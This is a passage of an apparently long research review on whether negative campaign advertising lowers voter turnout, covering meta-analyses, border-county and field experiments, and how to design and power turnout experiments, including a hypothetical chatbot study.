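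The criticism of recall is convincing, but the new estimate is less so. The estimate assumes that the instrument is related to voting only through exposure to ads, which the data can't fully confirm. For example, the amount of advertising in a person's area would be a bad instrument if campaigns also sent more canvassers there. The survey can't settle the question, because it implies that negative ads raise turnout under one set of assumptions and lower it under another.

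Ansolabehere and colleagues also reanalysed the 1992 Senate returns and reported that they confirmed the original findings. They concluded that experiments, surveys and election returns all agreed. But both sides used the same few dozen races, in states that differed in many ways besides the tone of their campaigns.

### Criticism and mudslinging

Both sides had mostly treated negative messages as one category. Kahn and Kenney (1999) argued in *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?* that people find relevant criticism useful but harsh or irrelevant attacks repellent. They examined 30 Senate races from 1990 using survey answers from 2,256 people.

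They scored the negativity of 183 television advertisements and counted critical paragraphs in 2,400 newspaper articles. To identify mudslinging, they asked campaign managers in interviews what the opponent's main themes had been. Most managers named topics such as economic policy, but some described a "smear" campaign or deceptive attacks. Losing candidates' managers were no more likely to say this than winners' managers. Of the managers whose opponents accused them of being too negative, 73% admitted that mudslinging was a main theme of their own campaign.

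People were more likely to report voting where advertisements and news coverage were more critical, but less likely where there was more mudslinging. For someone with a 60% chance of voting, a one-standard-deviation increase in the advertising measure was associated with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points, and the same increase in mudslinging with a fall of about the same size. Races with more negative advertisements also tended to have more mudslinging, so the two associations would often cancel out. This could be one reason why studies that measured only overall negativity found little.

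Mudslinging was linked to lower turnout among independents, people with little interest in campaigns and people who knew little about politics. Partisans and other people with strong ties to politics barely reacted to the tone of the campaign.

The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Kahn and Kenney multiplied the negativity of the advertisements by campaign spending and did not adjust for spending separately. Their measure therefore rose with spending as well as with negativity, so the apparent benefit of criticism may partly come from more campaigning.

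Everyone in a state experienced the same race, so there were only 30 campaigns to compare. The analysis appears to treat the 2,256 respondents as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they were, and they were only narrowly statistically significant. The survey also relied on people's own reports of whether they voted rather than official records.

### What the reviews found

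*The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements* (Lau, Sigelman and colleagues, 1999) was the first meta-analysis on this subject. It converted 123 findings from 52 studies to a common scale and combined them. It found that negative advertisements were no more effective than positive ones and did not seem especially harmful to the political system.

The literature had more than doubled by 2007, when Lau, Sigelman and Rovner reviewed 294 findings from 111 studies in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*. The table gives their averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Negative numbers mean that turnout, efficacy and the other outcomes were lower where advertising or campaigns were more negative. The adjusted averages give larger samples more weight and allow for imprecise survey questions.

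| Outcome | Number of findings | Simple average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended turnout | 21 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Knowledge of the campaign | 15 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

Across all 57 turnout findings, the adjusted average effect was 0.02, which is not statistically different from zero. Lau and colleagues found no general support for the idea that negative campaigning reduces turnout. Several research teams had analysed the same 1992 data, but counting their results only once made almost no difference.

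Even when the average is near zero, effects could be large enough to matter in a close election. When turnout is around 60%, one standard deviation is about 49 percentage points, so the adjusted figure for actual turnout corresponds to a rise of about 1.5 points. The 5% drop in the 1994 experiments would be about −0.10 on the same scale. The simple average for intended turnout, −0.08, is close to that but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

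That average shrinks almost to zero after adjustment, partly because larger studies count for more. Weighting by size is sensible when studies differ mainly in how much chance affects them. But a large survey that relies on people's memories can precisely estimate the wrong thing, and it would still count for more than a small experiment that controlled what people saw. "Actual turnout" is also a loose label, because some surveys in this literature, including Kahn and Kenney's, had only people's own reports of voting.

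Iyengar objected that the 1999 review had combined his team's experiments with others, most of which did not isolate negativity by changing only the tone of an advertisement. The 2007 review by Lau and colleagues found no consistent difference between experiments and surveys in their results for turnout. In the simple averages, however, studies with real candidates were more likely to show mobilization and studies with invented candidates were more likely to show demobilization, which hints that realism mattered.

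The review also found tentative signs that negative campaigns encourage partisans to vote and discourage independents. Only nine studies addressed this, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, even in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the standard two-sided one. In a 2012 post on The Monkey Cage, *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?*, a political scientist guessed that any such effect would be small.

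A split like this could change who votes without changing how many do. Suppose an electorate has 600 partisans with 65% turnout and 400 independents with 50% turnout, which makes 590 voters. If turnout rises by two points among the partisans and falls by three among the independents, 12 more partisans and 12 fewer independents vote. The total is still 590, but the independents' share of the vote drops from 33.9% to 31.9%. If most independents favoured the same candidate, that candidate loses votes.

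### How attitudes can worsen while turnout holds up

The average effects on efficacy and trust were small but fairly consistent. Their small size makes it less surprising that people could feel more powerless and distrustful without becoming less likely to vote.

In the 1992 survey, among people who didn't mention negative advertisements, 56% of those with low efficacy reported voting, compared with 92% of those with high efficacy. If these groups were the bottom and top thirds of a bell curve, their averages would be about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Even if efficacy caused the whole difference, a fall in efficacy of 0.04 standard deviations would reduce turnout by only about 0.7 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because people with high efficacy also tend to be more educated and more interested in politics. Many of the studies would have been too small or imprecise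 to detect such a change.

Negative advertisements may also give people reasons to vote. In the calculus of voting, an attack can weaken people's sense of duty, but it can also make the other candidate seem worse and so increase the benefit they see in their side winning. Kahn and Kenney suggest that people care more about avoiding losses than about making gains, so a warning about a bad candidate can be a strong motive. The small rise in campaign knowledge in the 2007 review fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

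Other people vote out of habit. Nearly everyone in the 1992 survey who had voted in 1988 voted again, whether or not they mentioned negative advertisements. A habitual voter can become more cynical during a campaign and still vote, so the advertisements would affect that person's answers about trust but not turnout.

Even accurate criticism of an advertisement can lower confidence in government. Ansolabehere and Iyengar ran three experiments with CNN reports that pointed out false or misleading statements in presidential advertisements. Republican and Democratic viewers showed no significant change in their intentions to vote or sense of efficacy. But among independents, 29% of those who saw a report about an advertisement expressed high confidence in government, compared with 38% of those who saw an unrelated story.

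Repeated exposure could matter more than any single message. In the 2007 review, efficacy, trust and satisfaction fell further when people saw more negative advertisements. Lau and colleagues considered the long-run implications "fairly alarming," although they noted that news coverage of the advertisements might be causing more of the harm than the advertisements. If disillusionment builds up over several campaigns, some people may stop voting years later, and a study of one election would not connect this to the advertisements.

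## Why did later studies of campaign tone reach different answers?

An average effect near zero could mean that negative advertisements don't affect turnout, or that they encourage some people to vote and discourage others. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement attacking a candidate. It helps the 500 who are undecided make up their minds, so they become two percentage points more likely to vote. Another 250 support the candidate under attack and become four points less likely to vote. The remaining 250 support the opponent and don't react. About ten more undecided people vote and about ten fewer of the candidate's supporters do, so turnout stays about the same although the candidate has lost supporters' votes.

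Much of the apparent disagreement among later studies comes from differences in what they compared or measured. Some compared negative advertisements with positive ones, and others compared negative advertisements with no advertisement. Several measured how many advertisements people saw rather than their tone.

### Negative advertisements in a national sample

Clinton and Lapinski (2004), in *"Targeted" Advertising and Voter Turnout*, tested the 1994 result on more than 10,200 eligible voters across the United States. A survey company had recruited them by dialling random telephone numbers, and gave them free internet access through their televisions in return for answering weekly surveys. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the participants watched real advertisements at home and said how likely they were to vote, and after the election they reported whether they had.

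In October, participants saw an advertisement promoting Al Gore's position on prescription drugs, an attack on George W. Bush over the same issue, or both. In the week before the election, other participants saw an attack on Bush's tax cuts and, before or after it, either a positive advertisement for Bush or an attack on Gore's spending. The table converts the estimated effects on reported voting into percentage points for someone who would otherwise have an 82% chance of voting.

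| Advertisements | Effect on reported voting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for Gore | +0.9 | −2.3 to +3.7 |
| Attack on Bush | +2.0 | −1.2 to +4.8 |
| Positive for Gore and attack on Bush | +1.0 | −2.3 to +4.0 |
| Attack on Bush and positive for Bush | +3.0 | +0.1 to +5.6 |
| Attack on Bush and attack on Gore | +0.8 | −2.3 to +3.7 |

None of the estimates is negative, which counts against a large demobilizing effect. But participants who saw two attacks could still have become about two points less likely to vote, enough to matter in a close election. Clinton and Lapinski concluded that there was little reason to keep investigating demobilization in presidential elections, but that goes further than their data allow. The study also relied on self-reported voting, and 29% of participants didn't complete the post-election survey.

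The October results are harder to interpret. The attack on Bush and the positive advertisement for Gore each made people more likely to say they were "certain to vote". For someone who otherwise had a 73% chance of saying so, the increase was between four and five percentage points. Tone made almost no difference, unlike in 1994. Yet people who saw both advertisements showed no clear increase, which is odd if each one has an effect when seen alone.

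A technical fault may explain this. The researchers had planned a randomized control group for October but never ran it. Instead, they compared viewers with 4,614 participants whose equipment hadn't shown the videos, and adjusted statistically for differences between the groups. Without that adjustment, the groups' voting intentions didn't differ significantly. The apparent boost could therefore reflect differences that the adjustment missed or created.

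Clinton and Lapinski also tested an idea from seven political consultants, who thought an advertisement's subject mattered more than its tone. An advertisement about prescription drugs, for instance, should mainly affect older people. As the consultants expected, the positive Gore advertisement made women and older people more likely to say they would vote. It had no such effect on people who also saw the attack on Bush. Contrary to the prediction, older people became less likely to say they would vote after seeing two attacks about taxes and spending.

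The analysis of reported voting included 51 combinations of an advertisement and a personal characteristic. Taken together, they showed no sign that the advertisements' effects differed between people. Independents were also no more sensitive to attacks than partisans. The interviews with consultants took place in 2001, after the experiment, so the consultants' successful predictions are weaker evidence than predictions recorded beforehand.

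### Attacks before and after people choose a candidate

People decide both whom to support and whether to vote. Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued that an attack can help people choose a candidate or discourage them from voting, depending on when they see it. Before they have chosen, criticism gives them a reason to prefer one candidate. Afterwards, criticism of their own candidate makes them doubt their choice, and staying home is easier than choosing again. Her theory predicts demobilization only among people who see an attack on a candidate they have already chosen.

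This could explain why, in the 1992 survey, remembering a negative advertisement was linked to voting mostly among people interviewed in September, when more voters were presumably still making up their minds. The theory also suggests a problem with experiments that show everyone an attack at the same time, because the reactions of decided and undecided voters could hide each other.

Krupnikov's *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout* (2014) combined an experiment with survey data. In the experiment, the candidates were fictional and called A and B, and some participants saw negative information only after choosing between them. Krupnikov repeated it with real names in case the labels had affected the result. People who decide early in a real campaign differ from those who decide late, so the main advantage of an experiment like this over a survey is that it can control the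 order of events.

For the survey analysis, Krupnikov used interviews from before and after the 2000 election and records of the advertising in each television market. She counted people as decided if they saw no chance of voting for the other candidate. This measure predicted later vote intentions well. On the day before the election, only 1.7% of Gore supporters who had ruled out Bush intended to vote for him, compared with 25% of those who had said there was some chance they would.

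Having chosen a candidate was associated with a 10-point lower chance of voting in places with an average amount of negative advertising and a 23-point lower chance in places with a lot of it. These figures are implausibly large. We would normally expect people who have chosen a candidate to be keener to vote, and randomized studies have found nothing close to a 23-point effect. The advertising wasn't randomized, and the outcome was again self-reported voting.

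People who watch no television provide a useful check, because television advertisements shouldn't affect them directly. Krupnikov found no statistically significant relationship between negative advertising and voting in this group, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. In 2000, turnout was 47% in Fresno, where most of the negative advertising came late, and between 58% and 61% in the Albany area, where most came early. This comparison is also only suggestive, because the two places differ in many other ways.

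The theory also assumes that people vote for a candidate they like. Someone who votes mainly to keep the other candidate out might turn out even after learning bad things about their own candidate. Krupnikov replies that people who vote this way tend to be strongly attached to a candidate and confident in their own influence, so late attacks probably wouldn't have discouraged them. That makes the theory harder to test on committed partisans, so it may be better to look for the effect among people less attached to their chosen candidate.

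### Neighbours in different television markets

Researchers can rarely decide which cities see presidential advertisements, but television market borders sometimes produce a similar comparison. US rules assign almost every county to one market, and cable companies must carry that market's local stations. Campaigns buy most television advertising for whole markets. Two neighbouring counties can therefore see very different numbers of advertisements because they are in different markets.

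In *Does Advertising Exposure Affect Turnout?*, Ashworth and Clinton (2007) compared southern and northern New Jersey during the 2000 presidential campaign. The southern counties are in the Philadelphia media market, so their residents saw advertisements aimed at voters in Pennsylvania, a battleground state. The northern counties are in the New York market, where the presidential campaigns had little reason to advertise. The study found no effect of this difference on turnout.

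Krasno and Green (2008) compared markets within the same state and also argued that advertising had no effect on turnout. In *Understanding the effect of political advertising on voter turnout*, Franz, Freedman and colleagues (2008) were unconvinced by Krasno and Green's measures of the amount and tone of advertising, their statistical model, and their assumption that the result would apply elsewhere. Both sides still agreed that advertising does little to reduce turnout overall.

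Overall turnout can stay the same while the mix of people who vote changes. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, looked for such a change in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. They compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different advertising markets, such as Fayette and Shelby in Illinois, two rural counties with about 22,000 residents each. Border counties contain about 5% of a typical market's population, so they probably have little influence on how many advertisements campaigns buy in that market.

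A simple comparison of all counties suggested that advertising raised turnout. The relationship disappeared when Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties, which suggests that it arose because campaigns advertised where more people were going to vote anyway. But advertising did affect vote shares. When the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the difference between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favour.

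The researchers examined official voting histories for millions of registered voters to find out whether people were switching sides or whether different people were voting. They compared partisans living close together on opposite sides of a market border. The gap in turnout between the two parties' supporters depended on which party advertised more, and this could explain much of the effect on vote shares.

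If advertisements only mobilized the sponsor's supporters, more advertising by both candidates should raise total turnout. It didn't, which is consistent with advertisements also discouraging the other side's supporters. But a mobilizing effect might also be too small to show up in total turnout. The study measured the amount of advertising rather than its tone, so it can't show whether attacks were responsible. Other local campaigning could also have affected the results, although the estimates were similar in states where the candidates had little reason to campaign.

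### Does positive advertising raise turnout?

Positive advertisements may have caused part of the gap in the 1994 experiments by encouraging people to vote. Gordon, Lovett and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this explanation in *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice*. The researchers used data on presidential advertisements in 75 television markets from September to November of 2000 and 2004, according to Business Insider's *The negative or positive tone of political ads*.

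Gordon and colleagues estimated the effects of tone on turnout and candidate choice together. Positive advertisements raised turnout, while negative ones were better at increasing the sponsor's share of the vote relative to the opponent's, so candidates face a trade-off. Positive advertising may work better where most people already support the candidate and mainly need to be persuaded to vote. The researchers calculated that a change in tone alone could alter the result of a close election.

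These findings don't necessarily contradict the television-border studies. If only positive advertisements raise turnout, a study that counts all advertisements together will find a smaller effect, perhaps too small to detect. But vote totals don't show whether a candidate lost vote share because supporters switched or because they stayed home while other people turned out. The model relies on assumptions about how people decide to separate these possibilities, so its results are less direct than those of an experiment with individual voting records.

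### Negative mail and calls

Field experiments avoid some of these assumptions because researchers can send messages to randomly chosen voters and check who votes. They are also a useful complement to the rest of the research, most of which has used hypothetical situations or stated intentions, as Agnihotri notes in *Impact of Negative Messages on Voter Turnout and Donations in the U.S.*

David Niven's 2006 study of negative campaign mail in a Florida mayoral race found higher turnout among people who were sent the mail. In two field experiments published in 2010, Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson varied whether campaign messages were positive or negative and found that tone made little difference. In a local election that many people ignore, even negative mail reminds them that a vote is coming up. Such a reminder may not help much in a presidential election. Comparing negative and positive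 messages removes the reminder's effect from the estimated effect of tone, since both kinds remind people to vote.

### Eight months of advertisements against Trump

The largest experiment took place during the 2020 presidential election. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising programme by Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit. The advertisements were intended to reduce support for Donald Trump and increase support for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

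Acronym randomly chose some people to receive none of its advertisements. Everyone else who met its criteria could see them, mainly on Facebook and Instagram. The target audience was people who, according to statistical models, were near the political centre and neither certain to vote nor certain to stay home. Those whom Facebook identified saw Acronym's advertisements an average of 754 times over eight months, far more than the one or two advertisements shown in most experiments.

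The analysis covered 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group. In official records, the average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.17). Aggarwal and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen size, and ruled out an average change of more than a third of a percentage point in either direction. This is much stronger evidence than a small study that fails to find an effect.

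The researchers then grouped people by a score from 0 to 100 that predicted their support for Trump. The table shows the estimated effect on turnout in each group, with approximate intervals based on rounded standard errors.

| Predicted support for Trump | People | Effect on turnout, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 522,918 | +0.4 | 0.0 to +0.8 |
| 40–50 | 485,371 | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |
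| 50–60 | 478,333 | −0.1 | −0.7 to +0.5 |
| 60–70 | 512,660 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 |

Turnout rose among people leaning towards Biden and fell among people leaning towards Trump, which is the pattern expected under differential demobilization. But chance could easily produce a fall as large as the one among Trump leaners. The difference between the two groups was 0.7 points, and if the advertisements affected both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3.6% of the time (p = 0.036). The study therefore provides some evidence that the advertisements affected the two groups differently, but much weaker evidence that they reduced turnout among Trump leaners.

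The effect on the vote margin was probably smaller than it looks. With 100,000 people leaning toward each candidate, these estimates imply 400 more voters in the Biden-leaning group and 300 fewer in the Trump-leaning group. But many people in each group would have voted for the other candidate. If scores of 35 and 65 represent a 35% and 65% chance of supporting Trump, and the people affected were typical of their groups, Biden's margin would improve by about 210 votes, not 700. It would improve by more if the advertisements mainly mobilized Biden's supporters and discouraged Trump's.

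People in the treatment group who never saw the advertisements also made the measured effect smaller. Facebook reported matching only 60% of the group to its users. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, because dropping people who weren't matched would have made the comparison no longer random. The results also don't apply to voters over 55, because Acronym hadn't kept a complete list of the treatment group, and the part an employee had saved included only people aged 18 to 55.

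The gap between Biden and Trump leaners was largest in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favour. Among people who voted in person on election day, it was 0.3 points in Trump's favour. Acronym started advertising earlier than most other groups, so it may have reached early voters before they had made up their minds or seen many competing messages. Some Biden leaners may also have voted early instead of on election day, which would increase early voting without affecting turnout. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and describe it as exploratory.

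The researchers had planned to compare people by age, race, gender, party registration and how close the 2016 election had been in their state. Party registration turned out to be missing for 72% of people, so in December 2020 they switched to the predicted Trump-support score. They had a good reason to switch and recorded the change before seeing final turnout, but they had already seen the early-voting data, which later showed the largest gap. This makes the result less convincing than if they had chosen the score before seeing any outcomes.

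Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original estimates in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. They also reanalyzed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies between people. This gave larger, statistically significant effects on average and in nearly all the groups. Geissler and colleagues attribute the difference to the method and don't think it undermines the original findings. Still, because both analyses used the same data, their different averages show how much a result can depend on statistical choices, even when assignment was random.

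The reason turnout changed is also unclear. The advertisements may have lowered some people's opinion of Trump until they no longer wanted to vote for him, or they may have made his supporters less enthusiastic and Biden's more enthusiastic without changing anyone's opinion of Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data on people's opinions or votes. *Negative Campaigns, Negative Votes?* (2025) points out that few studies have investigated how negative campaigns produce their effects.

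News coverage confused turnout with preference. Phys.org's *Study of massive 2020 digital ad campaign to impact US presidential race* (2023) reported that 0.4% more people had voted for Biden and 0.3% fewer for Trump. The figures described whether people leaning towards each candidate had voted at all. Someone who leaned towards Biden but voted for Trump would still have counted towards the increase.

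Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that $150,000 of Russian advertisements on Facebook could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. Their results do make such an effect much harder to believe, because Acronym's far more expensive programme achieved so little. But Acronym was trying to win people over, not to persuade them to boycott an election, and its content changed from mostly attacks on Trump to a mixture of attacks on him and praise for Biden. The experiment tested the campaign as a whole, so it can't show what a purely negative campaign, or one that openly discouraged voting, would do.

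### Choosing the comparisons in advance

A study of demobilization needs to report results separately for each side's supporters, because an attack can also put off supporters of the side it is meant to help. The Polarization Research Lab reviewed the research and concluded that negative campaigning does little to demobilize opponents and rarely helps the attacker, partly because of this reaction. Researchers who measured only the opponent's supporters could mistake a general fall in turnout for an advantage to the attacker.

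Testing the timing theory also requires knowing whether people had already chosen a candidate, and whether the message criticized that candidate or the other one. Pooling all negative messages would mix cases where the theory predicts lower turnout with cases where it predicts higher or unchanged turnout. Researchers should record people's preferences, and how settled those preferences are, before showing them any messages. Otherwise, a message could lead a former supporter to say they were undecided, which would put them in the wrong group.

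Dividing people into more groups creates more opportunities for false findings. If a message has no effect on anyone, each test at the usual 5% standard still has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is about 64%. A researcher who reported only the group with the most striking result could easily present a chance result as a real effect.

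One precaution is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% standard by the number of tests. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for differences by six characteristics, including predicted Trump support. If all six were equally important, the correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and their 0.036 would not pass. That threshold may be too strict, because they were mainly interested in partisan differences. But this argument is more convincing when researchers name their main comparison before seeing the results.

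Researchers also need to test the difference between groups directly. Finding a statistically significant effect among one candidate's supporters but not the other's doesn't show that the effects differ, since the second estimate may be less precise. A plan should therefore specify the outcome, the groups and how the groups will be compared. Researchers can still report unexpected patterns elsewhere in the data as exploratory and test them on new participants.

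## How do field experiments detect changes in turnout?

Field experiments on turnout date back to the 1920s, when the political scientist Harold Gosnell mailed reminders to register and vote to randomly chosen city blocks in Chicago. The reminders raised turnout by 1% in the 1924 presidential election and by 9% in the 1925 municipal election.

The method remained rare until Alan Gerber and Donald Green used it in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1998. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2016) later described a "burgeoning literature." Most of these experiments test messages that encourage people to vote, but the same design can show whether a message discourages them.

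### From the voter file to the voting record

In *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?* (1999), Gerber and Green started with a complete list of New Haven's registered voters. They kept households with one or two voters and left out post office boxes and Yale University addresses. They then randomly assigned voters to either a group that canvassers would try to visit or a control group.

On the four weekends before the November election, pairs of canvassers, most of them graduate students, knocked on doors. They gave one of three short nonpartisan appeals, about civic duty, the neighbourhood's political influence or the closeness of the election. After the election, Gerber and Green looked up who had voted and found turnout information for about 96% of their sample.

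Using official records avoids the errors of self-reported voting, and drawing the sample from the voter file makes each person's record easy to find. The main drawback is that the results cover only people who were already registered, so the experiment would not detect a message that stopped someone from registering.

| Group | People | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23,921 | 44.6% |
| Assigned to canvassing | 4,509 | 46.9% |
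| Assigned to canvassing and reached | 1,605 | 59.2% |
| Assigned to canvassing but not reached | 2,904 | 40.1% |

### Being assigned a visit and getting one

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average turnout between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control, whether or not they received the treatment. In New Haven it was 2.25 percentage points. It was small partly because the canvassers spoke to only 35.6% of the people on their list, and the estimate also includes the people they didn't speak to.

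Comparing the people the canvassers reached with everyone they didn't reach gives a misleading gap of about 15 points, because people who are at home and willing to open the door also tend to vote more. The same kind of mistake can make canvassing seem to lower turnout. Turnout was 4.5 points lower among people the canvassers failed to reach than in the control group, although nobody had discouraged them from voting.

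The complier effect is the average effect on people who receive the treatment when it is assigned to them. Researchers estimate it by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the contact rate. In New Haven, the estimate is 2.25 points divided by 0.356, or about 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 10.8.

Because assignment was random, about 35.6% of the control group would also have opened the door to a canvasser. The other 64.4% should have voted at about the same 40.1% rate as the people in the treatment group whom canvassers couldn't reach. Turnout in the whole control group was 44.6%, so turnout among its reachable members must have been about 52.9%. Turnout among the people canvassers reached was 59.2%, so the visits added 6.3 points. The remaining nine points or so of the 15-point gap were not caused by canvassing.

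The calculation assumes that the assignment had no effect on people the canvassers didn't reach. If someone heard about the visit from a housemate and voted because of it, dividing by the contact rate would count that vote as part of the effect on the people canvassers reached, and so overstate that effect. Dividing also doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the margin of error grows by the same factor as the estimate.

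The complier effect describes how harmful a conversation with a chatbot is to turnout among the people who have it, while the intention-to-treat effect is closer to what would happen to turnout in a town's election. If the conversation lowers turnout by three points among people who have it, but only a tenth of the town's voters do, the complier effect is a fall of three points and the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 0.3 points.

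Gerber and Green preferred a one-sided test of whether canvassing raised turnout, although their result was also statistically significant in a two-sided test. A one-sided test for a rise can't provide evidence of a fall, so a study looking for demobilization should use a two-sided test unless its researchers decided beforehand that they weren't interested in a rise.

The New Haven project also shows how a mistake in carrying out an experiment can look like demobilization. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (Gerber and Green, 2000) reported that canvassing raised turnout substantially, mail raised it slightly and phone calls didn't raise it. The original estimate for phone calls was a fall of about five percentage points. The political scientist Kosuke Imai argued in 2005 that this fall came from departures from the planned random assignment and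 that the calls had raised turnout. Gerber and Green disputed his analysis but corrected their data. J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* lists their correction and a replication of the disputed findings.

### Giving the control group a different conversation

Another way to deal with people who don't open the door is a placebo design, in which canvassers also visit the control group but talk about something else. In *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008), canvassers encouraged some people to vote and talked to others about recycling. The analysis can then leave out everyone who didn't answer, because the canvassers identified reachable people in the same way in both groups. The difference in turnout between people who heard the two messages directly estimates the complier effect.

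A placebo design makes the estimate more precise. In an ordinary design, people who never open the door add random variation but no information about the message's effect. In *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, Nickerson (2005) proved that placebo designs and some other protocols preserve statistical efficiency when researchers have trouble delivering a treatment.

The two visits have to be identical until the canvasser records that someone answered. If one canvasser opens with the election and the other with recycling, people who hate politics may shut the door only on the first. The people who stay to listen would then be more inclined to vote than those in the recycling group, which could hide a demobilizing effect. The same could happen with a chatbot if the invitation revealed the subject. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same invitation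 and analyzing everyone who starts a conversation, including those who leave early.

A placebo design also measures only the effect of the message compared with the placebo conversation. If any friendly visit makes people feel more connected to their community and more likely to vote, turnout will rise in both groups and the comparison won't show it. This helps isolate the effect of the political content, but it makes the design less useful for predicting what would happen if nobody visited.

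### How many people does an experiment need?

Most effects on turnout are small, so experiments have to be large. A common formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the expected turnout and d is the effect researchers want to detect, both as proportions, so one percentage point is 0.01. The formula is designed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

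The standard error measures how much the difference in turnout between two groups varies by chance. It equals √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the turnout rate and n is the number of people in each group. An estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it because their estimates would be smaller by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment must be large enough that the true effect equals 2.8 standard errors.

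With 50% turnout, the formula gives these figures:

| Effect on turnout | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.25 points | 627,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The New Haven groups were unequal in size, but a similar calculation shows that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an intention-to-treat effect of about 2.3 points, almost exactly what it found. It could easily have missed a slightly smaller effect.

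The sample size needed also depends on expected turnout. At 80% turnout, detecting a one-point effect takes about 25,100 people per group instead of 39,200, because there is less variation in who votes. Adjusting for past voting can also reduce the number of people needed, by about 30% if the adjustment explains 30% of the variation in turnout.

The required sample size grows quickly when few people accept the treatment. Suppose 30% of people accept an invitation to a conversation, and the conversation changes turnout among them by one percentage point. The intention-to-treat effect is then only 0.3 points. The table compares the sample sizes that an ordinary design and a placebo design would need.

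| | Ordinary design | Placebo design |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned per group | 436,000 | 131,000 |
| People invited in total | 436,000 | 261,000 |
| Conversations in total | 131,000 | 78,400 |

The placebo design is much cheaper here, even though it involves talking to the control group, but it isn't always cheaper. With equal groups, it saves invitations only if fewer than half of people accept. An ordinary design can also use a very large control group at almost no cost, since looking up someone's voting record is cheaper than talking to them. In Gerber and Green's New Haven experiment, the control group was more than five times as large as the canvassing group.

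### Telling the neighbours who voted

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) used the voter file to choose participants and to write the message. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they randomly assigned 180,002 households to a control group of about 100,000 or to one of four treatment groups of about 20,000 each. Each treatment household got one letter 11 days before the election.

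| Letter | Content | Turnout | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | A reminder that voting is a duty | 31.5% | +1.8 |
| Hawthorne | The same, and a notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | +2.5 |
| Self | The reminder and the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.8 |
| Neighbors | The reminder, the household's record and the neighbours' records | 37.8% | +8.1 |

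The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election. Because the researchers couldn't know who had opened the letters, these are intention-to-treat effects. The 8.1 points should therefore be compared with the 2.25 points for canvassing in New Haven, not with the 6.3 points among people who spoke to a canvasser.

Shaming people into voting could have backfired. Gerber and colleagues cite earlier research in which people littered more after being told not to. But the letters had about the same underlying effect on frequent and infrequent voters. Some recipients were unhappy, and many who got the Neighbors letter phoned to ask to be taken off the mailing list. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* suggests that the 2008 presidential contest later overshadowed the letters' effect.

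The Hawthorne letter raised turnout by 0.7 points more than the Civic Duty letter, apparently because people knew that researchers would be checking whether they voted. This matters for any study that has to tell participants its purpose. In a chatbot study, knowing that turnout will be checked could partly offset the effect of a discouraging conversation, and a survey interview before the election might do the same.

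The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't voted in the 2004 general election, on the grounds that many of these people had moved, died or registered twice. Such names make effects look smaller, because a letter can't change the behaviour of someone who no longer lives at the address. They also excluded households that were very likely to vote by absentee ballot or choose the Democratic primary, which had few real contests. These exclusions made an effect easier to find, but the figures don't describe all Michigan voters as a result. Statewide turnout was 17.7%, and a letter might achieve less in a better-known election.

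Assigning whole households also affects the statistics, because people who live together tend to behave alike. If housemates always made the same choice, 20,000 two-person households would provide no more information than 20,000 individuals. Gerber and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for this. They also checked that the five groups had similar ages, household sizes and voting histories before the letters went out, a check that can reveal the kind of problem Imai identified in New Haven.

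### Text messages to millions of people

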